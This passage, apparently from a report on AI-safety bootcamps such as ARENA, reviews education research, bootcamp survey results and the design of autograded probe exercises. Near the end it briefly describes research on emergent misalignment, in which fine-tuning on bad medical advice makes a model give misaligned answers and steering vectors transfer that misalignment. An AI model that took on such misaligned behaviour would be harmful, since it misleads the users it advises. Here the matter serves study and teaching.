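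The researchers think the labs failed because students focused on following the procedure. The instructor had thought hard about the physics when designing the experiment, so the students didn't have to. McDougall's notebooks carry a similar risk, since he makes most of the research decisions before students arrive. The comparison isn't exact, because a student who writes the code for path patching has to think about the mechanism more than someone who reads numbers off a meter. The physics students had also already heard the material in lectures, which left less for the lab to add.

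An earlier study, *Teaching critical thinking* (Holmes, Wieman and Bonn, 2015), tested the effect of having students practise the decisions. It compared two successive years of an introductory lab course at a Canadian university, with about 130 students in each. Both groups did the same experiments. In the second year, students also had instructions to compare their measurements, decide what the comparison meant, and act on the decision, usually by improving the measurements, and they received marks for doing so.

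To compare two measurements A and B, the students used the formula

t′ = (A − B) / √(δA² + δB²)

where δA and δB are the uncertainties. A value below 1 suggests that the measurements agree, or that they are too imprecise to show a difference. A value above 3 suggests that they really differ. Suppose a pendulum takes 1.803 seconds to swing back and forth from a small angle and 1.814 seconds from a larger one (the numbers are invented). If each time is uncertain by 0.01 seconds, the size of t′ is about 0.8, and a student might conclude that the angle makes no difference. If the student repeats the measurement and reduces each uncertainty to 0.002, it rises to 3.9. The textbook formula for a pendulum ignores this effect, so the student now has a reason to doubt the formula.

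The course gradually removed this support, starting with the written instructions, then the marks, and finally the instructors' help. By weeks 16 and 17, students in both years were working from identical instructions. Over half of the students who had practised the comparisons still proposed or made improvements to their methods, while almost none of the control group did.

In week 17, the simple model of an electrical circuit left out some of the resistance, so good data would not match it. More than three quarters of the students who had practised noticed this, nearly four times as many as in the control group, and over half explained it correctly. This is more impressive because in week 2 few students in either group questioned the model, and many in the new version of the course wanted better data so that it would match the theory.

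The difference lasted into the next year, when about a third of the students took a second lab course with different instructors and more complex experiments. In that course, 40% of those who had practised the comparisons correctly explained a flaw in a model, compared with 10% of the control group. This is some of the best evidence that guided practice can carry over to less guided work.

The experiment has some weaknesses. The groups came from different years, though their scores on physics tests were similar. The main rater knew which group each student belonged to, but a second rater, who didn't, marked about a tenth of the work and mostly agreed with the first. The control group never learned the t′ formula, so the researchers can't separate the effect of practising decisions from the effect of having a better tool for making them.

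The successful group began with more instructions than the control group, so the experiment also doesn't show that less guidance is better. Those instructions told students to judge whether their data was good enough and to act on that judgment, which neither the traditional lab nor a typical function stub requires.

Smith, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Direct Measurement of the Impact of Teaching Experimentation in Physics Labs*, made a tighter comparison within a single course. All the students had the same lectures, homework and exams, but some took highly structured labs that reinforced the lectures, while others took more open labs that taught experimentation. The open labs covered half as many physics concepts, yet exam results showed no measurable difference. Students in the open labs did more of what expert experimenters do and ended with better attitudes to experimental physics.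 This offers some reassurance to instructors who worry that teaching decision-making will take time from technical content, although these students also had lectures and homework to teach them the content.

Larger surveys show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence, because instructors chose their own kind of lab. Walsh, Lewandowski and Holmes surveyed more than 20,000 students at over 100 institutions and found better critical thinking in labs that focused on experimental skills than in labs that reinforced lectures. In *Open-ended versus guided laboratory activities* (2016), students' beliefs became slightly less expert-like in courses with only guided labs (d = −0.2) and slightly more expert-like in courses with some open-ended activities. But the students in the courses with open-ended activities started with more expert-like beliefs, so the two kinds of course may have attracted different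 people.

### When an assistant can fill the gap

Most of these experiments took place before students could ask a language model to do an exercise for them. In Anthropic's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once, with or without an AI assistant. All used Python regularly, but none knew Trio. They received starter code and a short explanation, wrote two features, and then took a quiz without help.

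The group with the assistant scored 50% on average, against 67% for the group that coded by hand (d = 0.74). The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The group that coded by hand ran into more errors and had to resolve them, which may be why they knew more about debugging.

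Some people who used the assistant still did well on the quiz. They asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then asked follow-up questions until they understood the code. The low scorers mostly let it write or debug the code for them. Shen and Tamkin didn't assign people to these ways of working, so the high scorers may simply have been more interested or more capable.

This study's participants resemble ARENA's students more closely than those in any other study described here, because they were adult programmers learning an unfamiliar library through a guided task. But the study was small, and participants took the quiz right after the task. A lower score on a Trio quiz doesn't necessarily mean that someone would do worse research a month later.

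Worked examples, which give students a solution to study, usually help beginners. Help from an assistant did harm, probably because an assistant can produce a solution that students never read. Van Merriënboer and de Croock thought that completion exercises worked because students had to read a program to finish it. A student with a coding agent can finish the program without reading it, so an instructor can't assume that the old results hold for notebooks that students complete with an agent's help.

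Two other 2026 papers fit this explanation, though neither settles it. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with simulated AI assistance available on request, then without it again. Those who used the assistance instead of reasoning for themselves tended to develop less skill. Participants chose when to ask for help, so those who were struggling may have asked more.

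*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. A practice pattern linked to AI use was associated with slower improvement, except among users on the rosters of elite programming competitions. Strong programmers may know how to use an AI assistant without giving up the practice, or may have less to learn from the exercises it does for them. McDougall's advice to do only the important exercises by hand is therefore probably safer for experienced participants than for weaker ones.

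### How far the results apply to alignment students

The evidence for guidance is strongest for the technical basics. The most important similarity between the novices in these studies and adults who are new to transformers or path patching is that neither group knows the topic. These adults will probably learn the mechanics faster from worked examples and partly written programs than from an open project. Their programming experience should shorten this stage, because they already have schemas for much of the surrounding code.

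These experiments are much weaker evidence about research judgment. The lessons in many of them took hours or less, whereas an alignment project can take months. Many of the participants were schoolchildren. The tests also tended to measure whether students had learned something the teacher already knew, such as a rule or a programming pattern. A researcher has to act sensibly when nobody knows the answer, and a student could improve at that without scoring higher on such a test.

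The experiment by Holmes, Wieman and Bonn comes closest to measuring research judgment, because it recorded what students did without prompting and followed some of them for a year. Together with Klahr's argument and the results for domain-general skills, it suggests that beginners should be explicitly taught how to make experimental decisions, then practice repeatedly with less and less help. These exercises would still be guided, but students would make decisions rather than fill in a stub. For example, a student whose probe scores 71% against a baseline of 68%, each uncertain by two points, would have to notice that t′ is only about 1 and decide what to do before claiming a success.

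This also helps explain the ARENA graduate's complaint. Someone who practises writing functions will probably improve mainly at writing functions. Their research may not improve much if the instructor made the experimental decisions, but that is as good a reason to add such decisions to the notebooks as to replace the notebooks with sprints.

Even the physics students didn't choose their own questions. The instructors picked the experiments and knew the models in some of them were flawed, so a careful student could find a disagreement between model and data within a three-hour session. An alignment student with an open problem may have nothing to find, or may be measuring the wrong thing. The physics results give some reason to think guided practice could help this student test a hypothesis, but very little evidence about whether it would help them choose one worth testing.

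## What the bootcamps' own results show

The experiments on programming, mathematics and physics tested what students had learned, but none of those students were learning alignment. Bootcamps do teach alignment to the people this report is about, but they have mostly measured the results by asking participants to rate themselves.

ARENA asks participants to score their skills from 1 (a complete beginner) to 10 (a complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. The table covers its four most recent completed runs, which all had the same five-week structure. Where a report gives two values for the same thing, the table uses the one in the report's summary.

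| | ARENA, fifth run (April–May 2025) | ARENA, sixth run (September–October 2025) | ARENA, seventh run (January–February 2026) | ARENA, eighth run (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Overall enjoyment | 9.3 | 8.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 |
| Enjoyment of the exercises | 8.7 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |
| Neural networks, before and after | 6.8 → 8.4 | 6.8 → 8.0 | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
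| Interpretability, before and after | 3.4 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, before and after | 3.2 → 6.4 | 3.2 → 5.8 | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Evaluations, before and after | 3.9 → 7.5 | 4.2 → 7.0 | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| Confirmed full-time safety positions | 8, most held before the course | 4 | None reported | 6, all held before the course |
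| In a hiring process | Not reported | At least 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Applying or planning to apply | 19 | 23 | 24 | 13 |

Participants' average self-ratings in interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations rose by 2.4 to 3.6 points in every run. The increase is too consistent to be a quirk of one group, but the results would look the same if people who finish any demanding course tend to rate themselves about three points higher.

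Participants estimated how long they would have needed to learn all four weeks of taught material alone, and by those estimates they learned 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast in the bootcamp. The benefit varied by subject. In the eighth run, they estimated that reinforcement learning would have taken them 3.3 weeks alone but evaluations only 1.3, so they could apparently have learned evaluations almost as quickly without the bootcamp.

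The job figures require the most careful reading, because most of the people with confirmed positions after the fifth and eighth runs had them before the course began. Across the four runs, ARENA's reports attribute at least five hiring processes and one part-time job to the course. That is a small number for 110 participants, but ARENA counted on the last day of the course, when few people could have found a job through it.

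### What the eighth run's participants said

Nine of the 26 participants in the eighth run chose interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum, and eight chose reinforcement learning. Their main complaint about the interpretability exercises was the pace, and some reported that they and others had finished only about half of the intended material. Some of the new alignment science sets also took longer than a day. People working at that pace probably missed the open-ended bonus sections.

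Only one person chose evaluations. Participants often found that week's exercises less polished than earlier ones, and said they got less immediate feedback on whether their work was on track. Some also wanted clearer guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Yet average confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.0 to 8.1. Those who asked for guidance may not be those who reported high confidence, but people can easily feel able to design an evaluation before they can tell whether it is good.

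ARENA reports less about open-ended work. Six participants thought the programme was too short, mainly because they wanted time to consolidate what they had learned, and several people suggested a longer capstone or more project time. Participants in the two previous runs had asked for longer capstones too. The eighth group also valued having both the hackathon and a capstone.

Even so, only three people in the eighth run named the capstone and careers week as their favourite part, compared with eight who chose the capstone in the fifth run. Someone who has just rushed a project might enjoy it less and still want more time for it. ARENA's reports don't include grades for the capstones, so they can't show whether a longer one would produce better research.

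Participants' only recorded comment on language models is a request for teaching on agentic coding (working with coding agents), which was among the most frequent requests for new material. ARENA doesn't report how many participants used an AI assistant for the exercises, or how much they used it. This makes the ratings harder to interpret, because a participant who feels confident about building a model might mean building it by hand or with an agent.

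Between ARENA's seventh and eighth runs, the estimated time to learn the transformer and interpretability material by studying alone fell from 3.2 weeks to 2.4, although ARENA had added new topics. The estimate for neural network fundamentals rose from 1.6 weeks to 2.6. The two groups' different backgrounds probably explain these changes better than improvements in assistants, which should help with both subjects. Twelve of the eighth group had or were pursuing a doctorate, compared with seven of the seventh, and many of them came from fields outside AI safety.

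### The surveys from TARA and ARBOx

Of the 21 people who started TARA's Saturday programme in 2025, 19 finished, and all 19 answered the final survey. TARA reports an average score of 9.43 out of 10 for how likely they were to recommend the programme. Fifteen were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before they started. One was less motivated, mainly because the curriculum was difficult.

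Each week, TARA also asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the previous week's ideas to a newcomer. They were moderately to very confident, and found the week on OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello, the hardest. This question is more concrete than a general rating out of 10, but nobody checked the explanations.

By the time of TARA's report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme. Three had part-time safety roles, which the organisers attributed directly to their project experience. When it advertised a later run, TARA (2026) reported that nine of the 15 graduates it had tracked from 2025 had obtained a fellowship or a safety role within a year.

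A follow-up after a year is much more useful than a survey on the last day, but people with good news may be easier to track. If all 15 people tracked came from the first run's 19 finishers, the true proportion could be between 47% and 68%, depending on what happened to the other four. TARA also counts fellowships and jobs together, so some of the nine may still have been in training.

ARBOx participants gave an average of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether the course had helped them develop technical skills. Lester, the president of OAISI, says this was much higher than their agreement with statements about how the course would look to others. He doesn't say how many people answered. Of 19 respondents from the second run, 14 were happy with its two-week length, five wanted it longer and none wanted it shorter. Lester acknowledges that ratings at the end of a programme can mislead, and says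 ARBOx was carrying out a six-month follow-up.

### Why the ratings are hard to interpret

A participant's idea of what counts as a 5 can change during a course. Someone who has read a few interpretability papers might rate themselves a 5 at the start. After a week of tracing circuits, they might realise they had been a 2 and now rate themselves a 6. The survey would record a gain of one point, although the participant believes they gained four. Some people in the sixth run told ARENA that their ratings understated their progress for this reason.

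At the end of the seventh run, ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves and got it about right. In the eighth run, most thought they had been accurate, a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves, and two thought they had overestimated themselves. The survey exaggerates the gain for anyone whose first rating was too low, so inaccurate first ratings don't consistently make ARENA look worse than it is.

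ARENA could improve the survey by asking participants on the last day to rate both their current skill and their skill at the start, so that they apply the same standard to each. Participants who have just spent five weeks on the program would still want to believe they learned a lot.

Confidence also rose more for specific tasks than for whole subjects. In the eighth run, participants' confidence that they could build an agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, rose from 2.9 to 7.6, while their rating for reinforcement learning as a whole only reached 6.0. Sixteen of the 26 rated themselves 10 out of 10 for building a one-layer transformer from scratch. They had recently done these tasks as exercises, but when asked about a whole subject, they think of everything they haven't tried. The high scores are believable evidence that people can repeat what they practised,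 but not that they can choose the right algorithm for an unfamiliar problem.

ARENA also selects its participants. The eighth run attracted 571 applications, and 26 people, about one applicant in 22, completed the course. Eight of the 26 came from safety work or fellowships. Applicants took a coding test and had interviews, and one of ARENA's main criteria is how likely someone is to pursue AI safety instead of general AI development. Most graduates would therefore probably plan to work in the field whatever the course had taught them.

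The biggest gap in these results is that no bootcamp reports testing research performance, for example by giving participants an unfamiliar question before and after the course and comparing the quality of their answers. Harvard's course evaluation, in which students asked for more project time and more exercises, has the same limitation.

### The dispute over signalling

TheManxLoiner argued in *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that ARENA benefits the field most by signalling to other programmes whom to admit. Many participants have done safety research before they arrive. At least four people who attended ARBOx, which lasts two weeks, went on to selective fellowships, one at Anthropic, two at LASR Labs and one at MATS. If people can reach the same fellowships after two weeks, ARENA's other three weeks may not add much.

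TheManxLoiner later suggested that "signalling" might be the wrong word. The bootcamps and fellowships have similar selection processes, so anyone ARBOx admits probably has a good chance of a fellowship even if ARBOx teaches them nothing. If selection is the explanation, the four would have succeeded without ARBOx. If signalling is, ARBOx helped them, but only by making their applications look better.

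JamesH thought the four cases could equally show that a structured course makes people better applicants, and they do fit both explanations. Deciding between the explanations would require knowing at least how many ARBOx graduates applied for fellowships and how comparable people fared without the course.

JamesH said that an unpublished ARENA analysis of applicants close to the borderline for admission found that attending affected what they did later. Applicants who just got in should be about as capable as those who just missed out, so selection is less likely to explain a difference in their later careers. But only those who got in can put ARENA on an application, and JamesH conceded that signalling could explain the effect. Without published numbers, readers also can't judge how large the effect was or how similar the two groups were.

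Another reader pointed out that people who take ARENA after MATS can't be doing it for the signal, since MATS already provides a stronger one. TheManxLoiner replied that this would be a "counter-signal", because others might wonder why they needed ARENA. That reply supports the reader's point, since anyone who takes ARENA despite the counter-signal presumably expects to learn something, even if TheManxLoiner thinks they would learn more from sprints.

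Lester counted the confidence and direction that people get from ARBOx as real gains. He suggested that these probably don't grow in proportion to course length, which would explain how a two-week course could have such a good record. Participants who already had research experience found ARBOx no less useful for their technical skills, though he cautioned that many other differences between participants could explain this. He expected people with enough time to learn more from five weeks of ARENA and a few sprints than from two weeks of ARBOx, three weeks of something else and the same sprints.

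TheManxLoiner accepted that attending ARENA is better than not attending, because people work much harder there. The remaining dispute is whether they should spend that time on notebooks or sprints. Signalling has little bearing on this, because a selective programme of sprints would also admit people who were likely to succeed, and its name would look good on an application.

### Separating the exercises from everything around them

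The same applies to much of what participants value, such as the London office and its guest speakers. To defend the notebooks in particular, ARENA would have to show that they add something that projects in the same setting wouldn't.

The estimates of how long people would take to learn the material alone measure the benefit of the bootcamp setting, not of the notebooks, because the notebooks are the same in both settings. One participant in the eighth run said the main benefit was having the structure and motivation to do the work at all, more than learning it faster. On average, TARA's participants put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum independently at 41.8%, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower.

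Nearly everyone finished TARA, which met only on Saturdays. This suggests that people can get through a good part of the notebooks without giving up their jobs, provided they have regular meetings and fellow participants. But they covered less material than people at ARENA, and had a deposit to recover.

ARENA asked participants about the most valuable thing they gained. Their answers come closest to separating these benefits, but they changed from run to run. In the sixth run, 14 people mentioned personal connections, 13 mentioned confidence and 11 mentioned technical skills. In the eighth, 18 mentioned skills, 12 mentioned connections and only five mentioned confidence. The eighth group started with lower ratings in most subjects, so they may have had more to learn.

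Even the technical skills didn't necessarily come from the notebooks. Many participants in ARENA's eighth run credited pair programming with much of their technical learning, and several named the teaching assistants' help as one of the best things about the program. But opinions about pair programming varied more than opinions about anything else in that run, and some TARA participants felt that a mismatch in skill had slowed them down.

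### A comparison that could settle the question

An experiment could separate these effects by assigning people to different kinds of training by lot. Organisers would first select applicants who were good enough for any of the groups. They would then sort them by coding ability and prior knowledge, and draw lots among similar people. Three groups would answer most of the question:

| Group | Four weeks of work | Setting |
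|---|---|---|
| Notebooks together | ARENA's guided exercises | Full-time in a shared office, with staff support |
| Sprints together | Four one-week research projects | The same office, hours and amount of staff support |
| Notebooks alone | ARENA's guided exercises | Full-time at home, with living costs paid but no staff support |

Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the exercises, and comparing the first and third would show what colleagues and staff add. Adding a fourth group that did the notebooks together on Saturdays could show the effect of full-time attendance, but would require more people and several more months.

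Afterwards, everyone would get the same research task on a topic that none of the groups had studied, with the same computing budget and coding assistants. They might have three days to find out whether a model that flatters users in English also does so in other languages. Experienced researchers would judge the results without knowing who wrote them or which group that person was in. The organisers would repeat the exercise with a new question six months later, since some benefits may fade and others may appear only after people have done more research.

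The judges wouldn't see anyone's CV, so a famous bootcamp's name couldn't improve the scores. Assigning people to groups by lot would prevent selection bias, as long as the organisers counted everyone in their assigned group, including people who dropped out. Otherwise, if the weakest people left the sprints, that group's average would rise even if nobody had learned more.

The case for notebooks is that they prepare people for research, so research is a reasonable thing to test, even though the sprint group would have practised similar tasks. The organisers could add a second task, such as finding a mistake in someone else's path patching code, to see whether the sprint group had missed anything technical. They should also report results separately for people who already knew the notebook material, since JamesH expects sprints to work better for them.

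The main obstacle is the number of people. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about

n = 16 / d²

people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. For a moderate effect of 0.5, that means 64 people in each group, or 128 to compare notebooks with sprints. ARENA teaches about 75 people a year, so it would need almost two years to reach that number. If it split a single run of 26 into two groups of 13, it would probably only notice an effect of about 1.1, which is larger than most teaching methods achieve.

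Organisers would have to combine several runs, and each run should contain both groups. If one run did only notebooks and the next did only sprints, any other difference between the runs would affect the comparison. In the eighth run, for example, participants slept badly during heatwaves in rooms without air conditioning. People in different groups would learn from each other over lunch, which might make the groups' results more similar, but that seems a smaller problem.

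ARENA had far more applicants for its eighth run than it could admit, so it could probably find enough suitable people. It would still have to pay mentors and judges, and persuade applicants to accept being randomly assigned to a group.

A much cheaper start would be to add a one-day research task to the surveys that ARENA already runs. Half the participants would answer one question at the start of the course and another at the end, and the other half would answer them in the opposite order. Judges would grade all the work without knowing when anyone had done it. This would show whether people do better research at the end than at the start, but without a comparison group it couldn't show whether notebooks are better than sprints.

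## What automated tests can grade, and how to set and grade an open extension

Experienced researchers can judge a one-day research task, but someone has to read every answer, and two readers may disagree. An automated test takes almost no effort to rerun and gives the same result each time. Instructors therefore have a strong incentive to set work that a test can grade, even when they would rather teach something else.

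### How a test compares two functions

A typical test of a function stub checks that the student's output has the same shape as the reference solution's and that every number matches within a small tolerance. The tolerance is needed because rounding can make the outputs of two correct functions differ in the last digit.

Suppose an exercise on the truth probe asks for a function that returns both a direction and a threshold. In this invented example, each activation has two numbers instead of several thousand:

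| Statement | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 0) | 8 |
| True | (4, 2) | 20 |
| False | (−2, 0) | −8 |
| False | (0, −2) | −4 |

The true activations average (3, 1) and the false ones (−1, −1), so the direction, their difference, is (4, 2). To score a statement, the function multiplies its activation by the direction, number by number, and adds the results. The first statement scores 4 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 8. The true statements average 14 and the false ones −6, so the correct threshold is the midpoint, 4. Implicit Personalization's *Probes*, the documentation for a tool that trains probes on personas, uses the same midpoint rule.

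A student who forgets the midpoint and uses 0 as the threshold still classifies all four statements correctly, as would anyone with a threshold between −4 and 8, and so passes a test that checks only those classifications. But a new false statement with an activation of (0.5, 0.5) scores 3, which the student's function classifies as true and the correct function classifies as false.

Using zero as the threshold is an easy mistake to make because it sometimes works. arena-in-12-weeks' *Linear probes*, an anonymous study page for ARENA's probing notebook, introduces the method with made-up data and a threshold of 0, and gets 99% accuracy. The two groups in that data lie at equal distances on either side of zero, so the midpoint between them is very close to 0. Real activations may not be centered on zero, and a student who copies the line of code into a project could get poor results without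 knowing why.

Adding the statement at (0.5, 0.5) to the test would catch this student, but any threshold from 3 to 8 would still pass. It's more reliable to compare the direction and threshold themselves, using data that exposes likely mistakes:

```python
def test_fit_probe(fit_probe):
    true = tensor([[7., 0.], [9., 2.], [11., 4.]])
    false = tensor([[3., 0.], [5., -2.]])
    direction, threshold = fit_probe(true, false)
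    assert_close(direction, tensor([5., 3.]))
    assert_close(threshold, tensor(34.))
```

Here the instructor has added 5 to the first number in each activation, so both groups now score above zero and a threshold of 0 would call every statement true. The instructor has also added a third true statement to catch students who average all the scores together instead of averaging each group first. With two statements in each group, both methods give the same threshold. With three true statements and two false ones, the correct threshold is 34, but averaging all the scores gives 37.4.

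A strict test can also reject good work. If a student rescales the direction to length 1 and adjusts the threshold to match, the function classifies every statement as the reference solution does but fails the test. The instructor can prevent this by specifying the scale in the docstring, which takes a small decision away from the student. For a task with many good designs, such as building an agent, the instructor would have to specify so much that the student would have little left to design.

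### What a passed test doesn't show

Even the better test can't show that the direction has anything to do with truth. It supplies arrays of numbers and checks the arithmetic done on them, and that arithmetic would be the same if the numbers came from long and short sentences instead of true and false ones.

arena-in-12-weeks has a good example of this. The page's author invented 200 statements, each represented by seven numbers. The first number stands for length, and in the training data the true statements are always the longer ones. The other six numbers are random. A difference-of-means probe classifies all the training statements correctly. In the second set, where the author made the false statements longer, it gets every one wrong. A probe that had learned nothing would get about half of them right, so a score of zero shows that this one had learned to detect length. The code that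 calculates the direction contains no mistake.

A test is also only as reliable as its reference solution. The ARENA graduate who wrote advice for independent students wasn't entirely sure that the PPO notebook was correct. If a reference function contains an error, a student who writes the correct version will fail the test and probably conclude that they have misunderstood the algorithm.

A student's probe can work while the student still misses the most interesting thing about the model. *One axis and two features* describes a puzzle from BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, in which a small text classifier stored two independent features along a single direction, one in the sign of the score and the other in its size. Suppose the possible scores are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A threshold at 0 separates the negative scores from the positive ones, but no single threshold separates −3 and 3 from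 −1 and 1. A linear probe therefore finds the first feature and misses the second. The solver found the second feature by continuing to ask what else could explain the data, which a student has little reason to do once every test has passed.

### Students who rely on the grader

An autograder is a program that runs tests on students' work and often turns the results into a grade. *A Berkeley View of Teaching CS at Scale* (2020) describes one for courses of 500 to 1,500 students, who can run the tests on their own computers at any time. Many now rerun them after every change to their code. ARENA's students can do the same. A failed test is useful if the student stops to work out what went wrong, but some students just keep changing their code until the test passes.

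Baniassad, Zamprogno and colleagues (2021), in *STOP THE (AUTOGRADER) INSANITY*, tried to discourage this in a third-year software engineering course at the University of British Columbia. Students worked in pairs on a program of about a thousand lines, which the autograder checked with 42 tests. In the winter term of 2020, the staff began penalizing regressions, meaning submissions that scored lower than the one before. Each pair permanently lost half of every drop except its worst, so a penalized drop from 89 to 87 limited the pair's final score to 99 at most.

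| | Autumn 2019, no penalty | Winter 2020, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 163 | 137 |
| Average submissions per pair | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| Pairs with at least one regression | 46% | 6.5% |
| Median grade | 97% | 96% |
| Mean grade | 92% | 82% |

Students relied on the grader much less. Of the 241 who answered a survey, 83 said they tested their own code more, but 50 mentioned stress. Some pairs stopped at 90 or 95% because they didn't want to risk a penalty, and one missed the deadline after waiting too long to submit. Baniassad and colleagues emphasise that the median grade barely changed, but the mean fell by ten points, so some pairs must have done much worse. The researchers suspect that the old grades were too high because students could experiment with the grader at no risk, though they call this conjecture.

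The comparison has other problems. The staff had also removed a 12-hour wait between grades and stopped giving marks for test coverage (the share of the program that students' own tests run). In the autumn data, they couldn't tell requests for a grade from uploads of unfinished work, so submissions may have fallen partly because students made fewer of those uploads. They also couldn't measure whether students' tests were any good.

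*Evaluation of Submission Limits and Regression Penalties to Improve Student Behavior* (2023) compared two remedies more fairly, in a third-year database course at the same university. For the midterm exam, staff randomly assigned students either a limit on submissions or unlimited submissions with a regression penalty. Both policies cut trial-and-error guessing and similar behaviour by up to 85%, and students generally preferred the limit. The comparison between the two policies was randomized, but the comparison with unrestricted grading relies on students from a different semester.

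Submission limits don't always have the effect instructors want. *A Comparison of Immediate and Scheduled Feedback in Introductory Programming Projects* (Leinonen, Denny and Whalley, 2022) describes an earlier course that gave students an energy bar like those in mobile games. Each submission used some energy, which slowly returned. The instructors wanted students to start earlier, but students only submitted less often. In their own course of over 900 students, Leinonen and colleagues gave feedback at two fixed dates before the deadline one year. The next year they gave immediate feedback, with two free submissions for each task and an extra 10% penalty for each one after that. Submission patterns differed between the two years, especially among weaker students, but the project had also changed.

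Resubmitting isn't necessarily a bad habit. In *Teaching Python programming with automatic assessment and feedback provision* (2015), only the first submission of one assignment counted towards the grade, yet 109 of 423 students submitted revised versions with nothing to gain except the feedback. In *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* (2025), a study at five community colleges, about 34% of students who didn't check the feedback on an imperfect submission scored higher on the next attempt, and those who did check it were significantly more likely to improve. Careful students may both read feedback and write better code, so the feedback might explain only part of the difference.

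ARENA doesn't grade its exercises, so it can't deduct marks. It could instead ask students to write tests. Baniassad and colleagues mention autograders that run a student's tests on deliberately faulty programs and count how many faults the tests catch. For the probe, an instructor could prepare one correct function, one with a threshold of 0 and one that averages all the scores together. Students would have to find data on which the correct function passes and the others fail. A computer could still mark the exercise in seconds, but students would have to think about how a plausible result could be wrong in order to pass.

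### Turning the probe exercise into an open extension

A student with a working probe can ask whether it tracks truth or something correlated with truth. In an open extension on this question, the instructor still provides the model, the tested function and a first set of statements, but students choose a rival explanation, find data that could distinguish it from truth, and add a control. Before running anything, they write down what they expect and what result would change their minds.

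*ARENA chapter 1.3.1 · Linear Probes*, an unofficial guide to the notebook, warns that a probe may detect what sounds plausible instead of what is true. Likelihood is a good rival explanation for a student to start with, because language models often give true sentences a higher probability than false ones. "Beijing is in China" is both true and likely, so a student learns little from seeing the probe classify it correctly.

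The student needs sentences that are true but unlikely, or likely but false. In the comments on *How well do truth probes generalise*, one reader recommends negated statements such as "The city of Beijing is not in China." The reader measured the correlation between truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B, a large language model, gave each sentence. It was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities and −0.89 for negated translations from Spanish, so false sentences tended to be more likely. A probe that tracked likelihood should get most of these sentences wrong.

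A student might predict that a probe trained on ordinary sentences will classify at least 80% of 200 negated ones correctly, and agree to reject the explanation that the probe detects truth if it gets fewer than 40% right. Writing down thresholds like these invented ones beforehand makes it harder to call every result a success.

| Accuracy on negated sentences | What it suggests | What to try next |
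|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Likelihood alone doesn't explain the probe's success | Sentences on a different subject, or common misconceptions |
| About 50% | The probe doesn't carry over to negated sentences, and neither explanation predicted this | A new probe trained on negated sentences, to see whether this layer represents their truth at all |
| Below 40% | The probe tends to get truth backwards | Data that separates likelihood from other explanations |

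If accuracy is low, the student still can't be sure that the probe tracks likelihood, because a probe that ignored the word "not" would also call "Beijing is not in China" true. Testing the probe on common misconceptions would help separate these explanations, since people repeat them often and they are false without containing "not". The student should also allow for chance. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error on 200 sentences is about 3.5 percentage points, so 53% can't be distinguished from guessing. The error will be larger if many of the sentences are about the same few cities.

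The same reader reports that truth probes often do well on negated sentences. Anyone who finds that comment will know roughly what to expect, so an instructor who wants a question students can't look up should change the model, the language or the subject. A smaller model might also be more practical. According to arena-in-12-weeks, the ARENA notebook uses a model that needs about 26 gigabytes of memory, more than a free Colab GPU has. Alternatively, the staff could collect the students' sentences, extract the activations overnight and return them as files.

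Students also need to know what each control is for. If they shuffle the labels and retrain the probe, its accuracy on new sentences should drop to chance. If it doesn't, the code is probably leaking information from the training sentences into the test set. A classifier that sees only the length of each sentence shows whether length alone predicts the label. Bau Lab's *Tutorial*, from Northeastern's course, recommends balancing other properties that vary with the one being studied. For example, a student training a probe to detect tense should check that the past-tense sentences aren't also the sad ones.

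Even a strong group can leave out an important control. *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment* describes a capstone from ARENA's fifth run, in which Tennant, Timm and colleagues replicated emergent misalignment and tried to reverse it. One mitigation involved further fine-tuning on text about AI. A reader of the post thought that fine-tuning on ordinary text might have worked just as well, by making the model forget its bad training. Without that comparison, the group couldn't tell whether the content of the text mattered. Their code could have passed all its tests with this control still missing.

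ARENA's participants mostly skip the bonus sections for lack of time, so few students are likely to do this extension if it comes at the end of a notebook. It would be better to cut some exercises and reserve the last two hours of the day for it. Two hours is probably enough to test one set of sentences with one control if students start with a working probe.

Openness can also leave students guessing what the author wants, as with the agent exercises that the ARENA graduate called "fuzzy". The instructions for an extension should therefore state which decisions are up to the student and that the grade doesn't depend on a particular result. The same graduate had a better experience with an exercise on writing evaluation questions, though it was open-ended and its difficulty depended heavily on which model property a person chose to test. The graduate struggled with it but learned a lot about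 writing prompts.

### Explaining a failed experiment

ARENA's exercise on a failed steering experiment trains judgment inside a guided notebook. It belongs to a set based mainly on research by Anna Soligo and Edward Turner. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of this steering that works. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. For each of its 48 layers, the researchers calculated the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers, as in the truth probe. Adding these directions to the ordinary chat model's activations could make that model misaligned too.

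In ARENA's exercise, where steering fails, a student might suspect that the added vector is too small, comes from the wrong layer, or represents medicine more than misalignment. The student can test each idea with another experiment. For example, if the vector is too small, a larger one should produce misaligned answers, but if it only produces nonsense, the student should look for another explanation.

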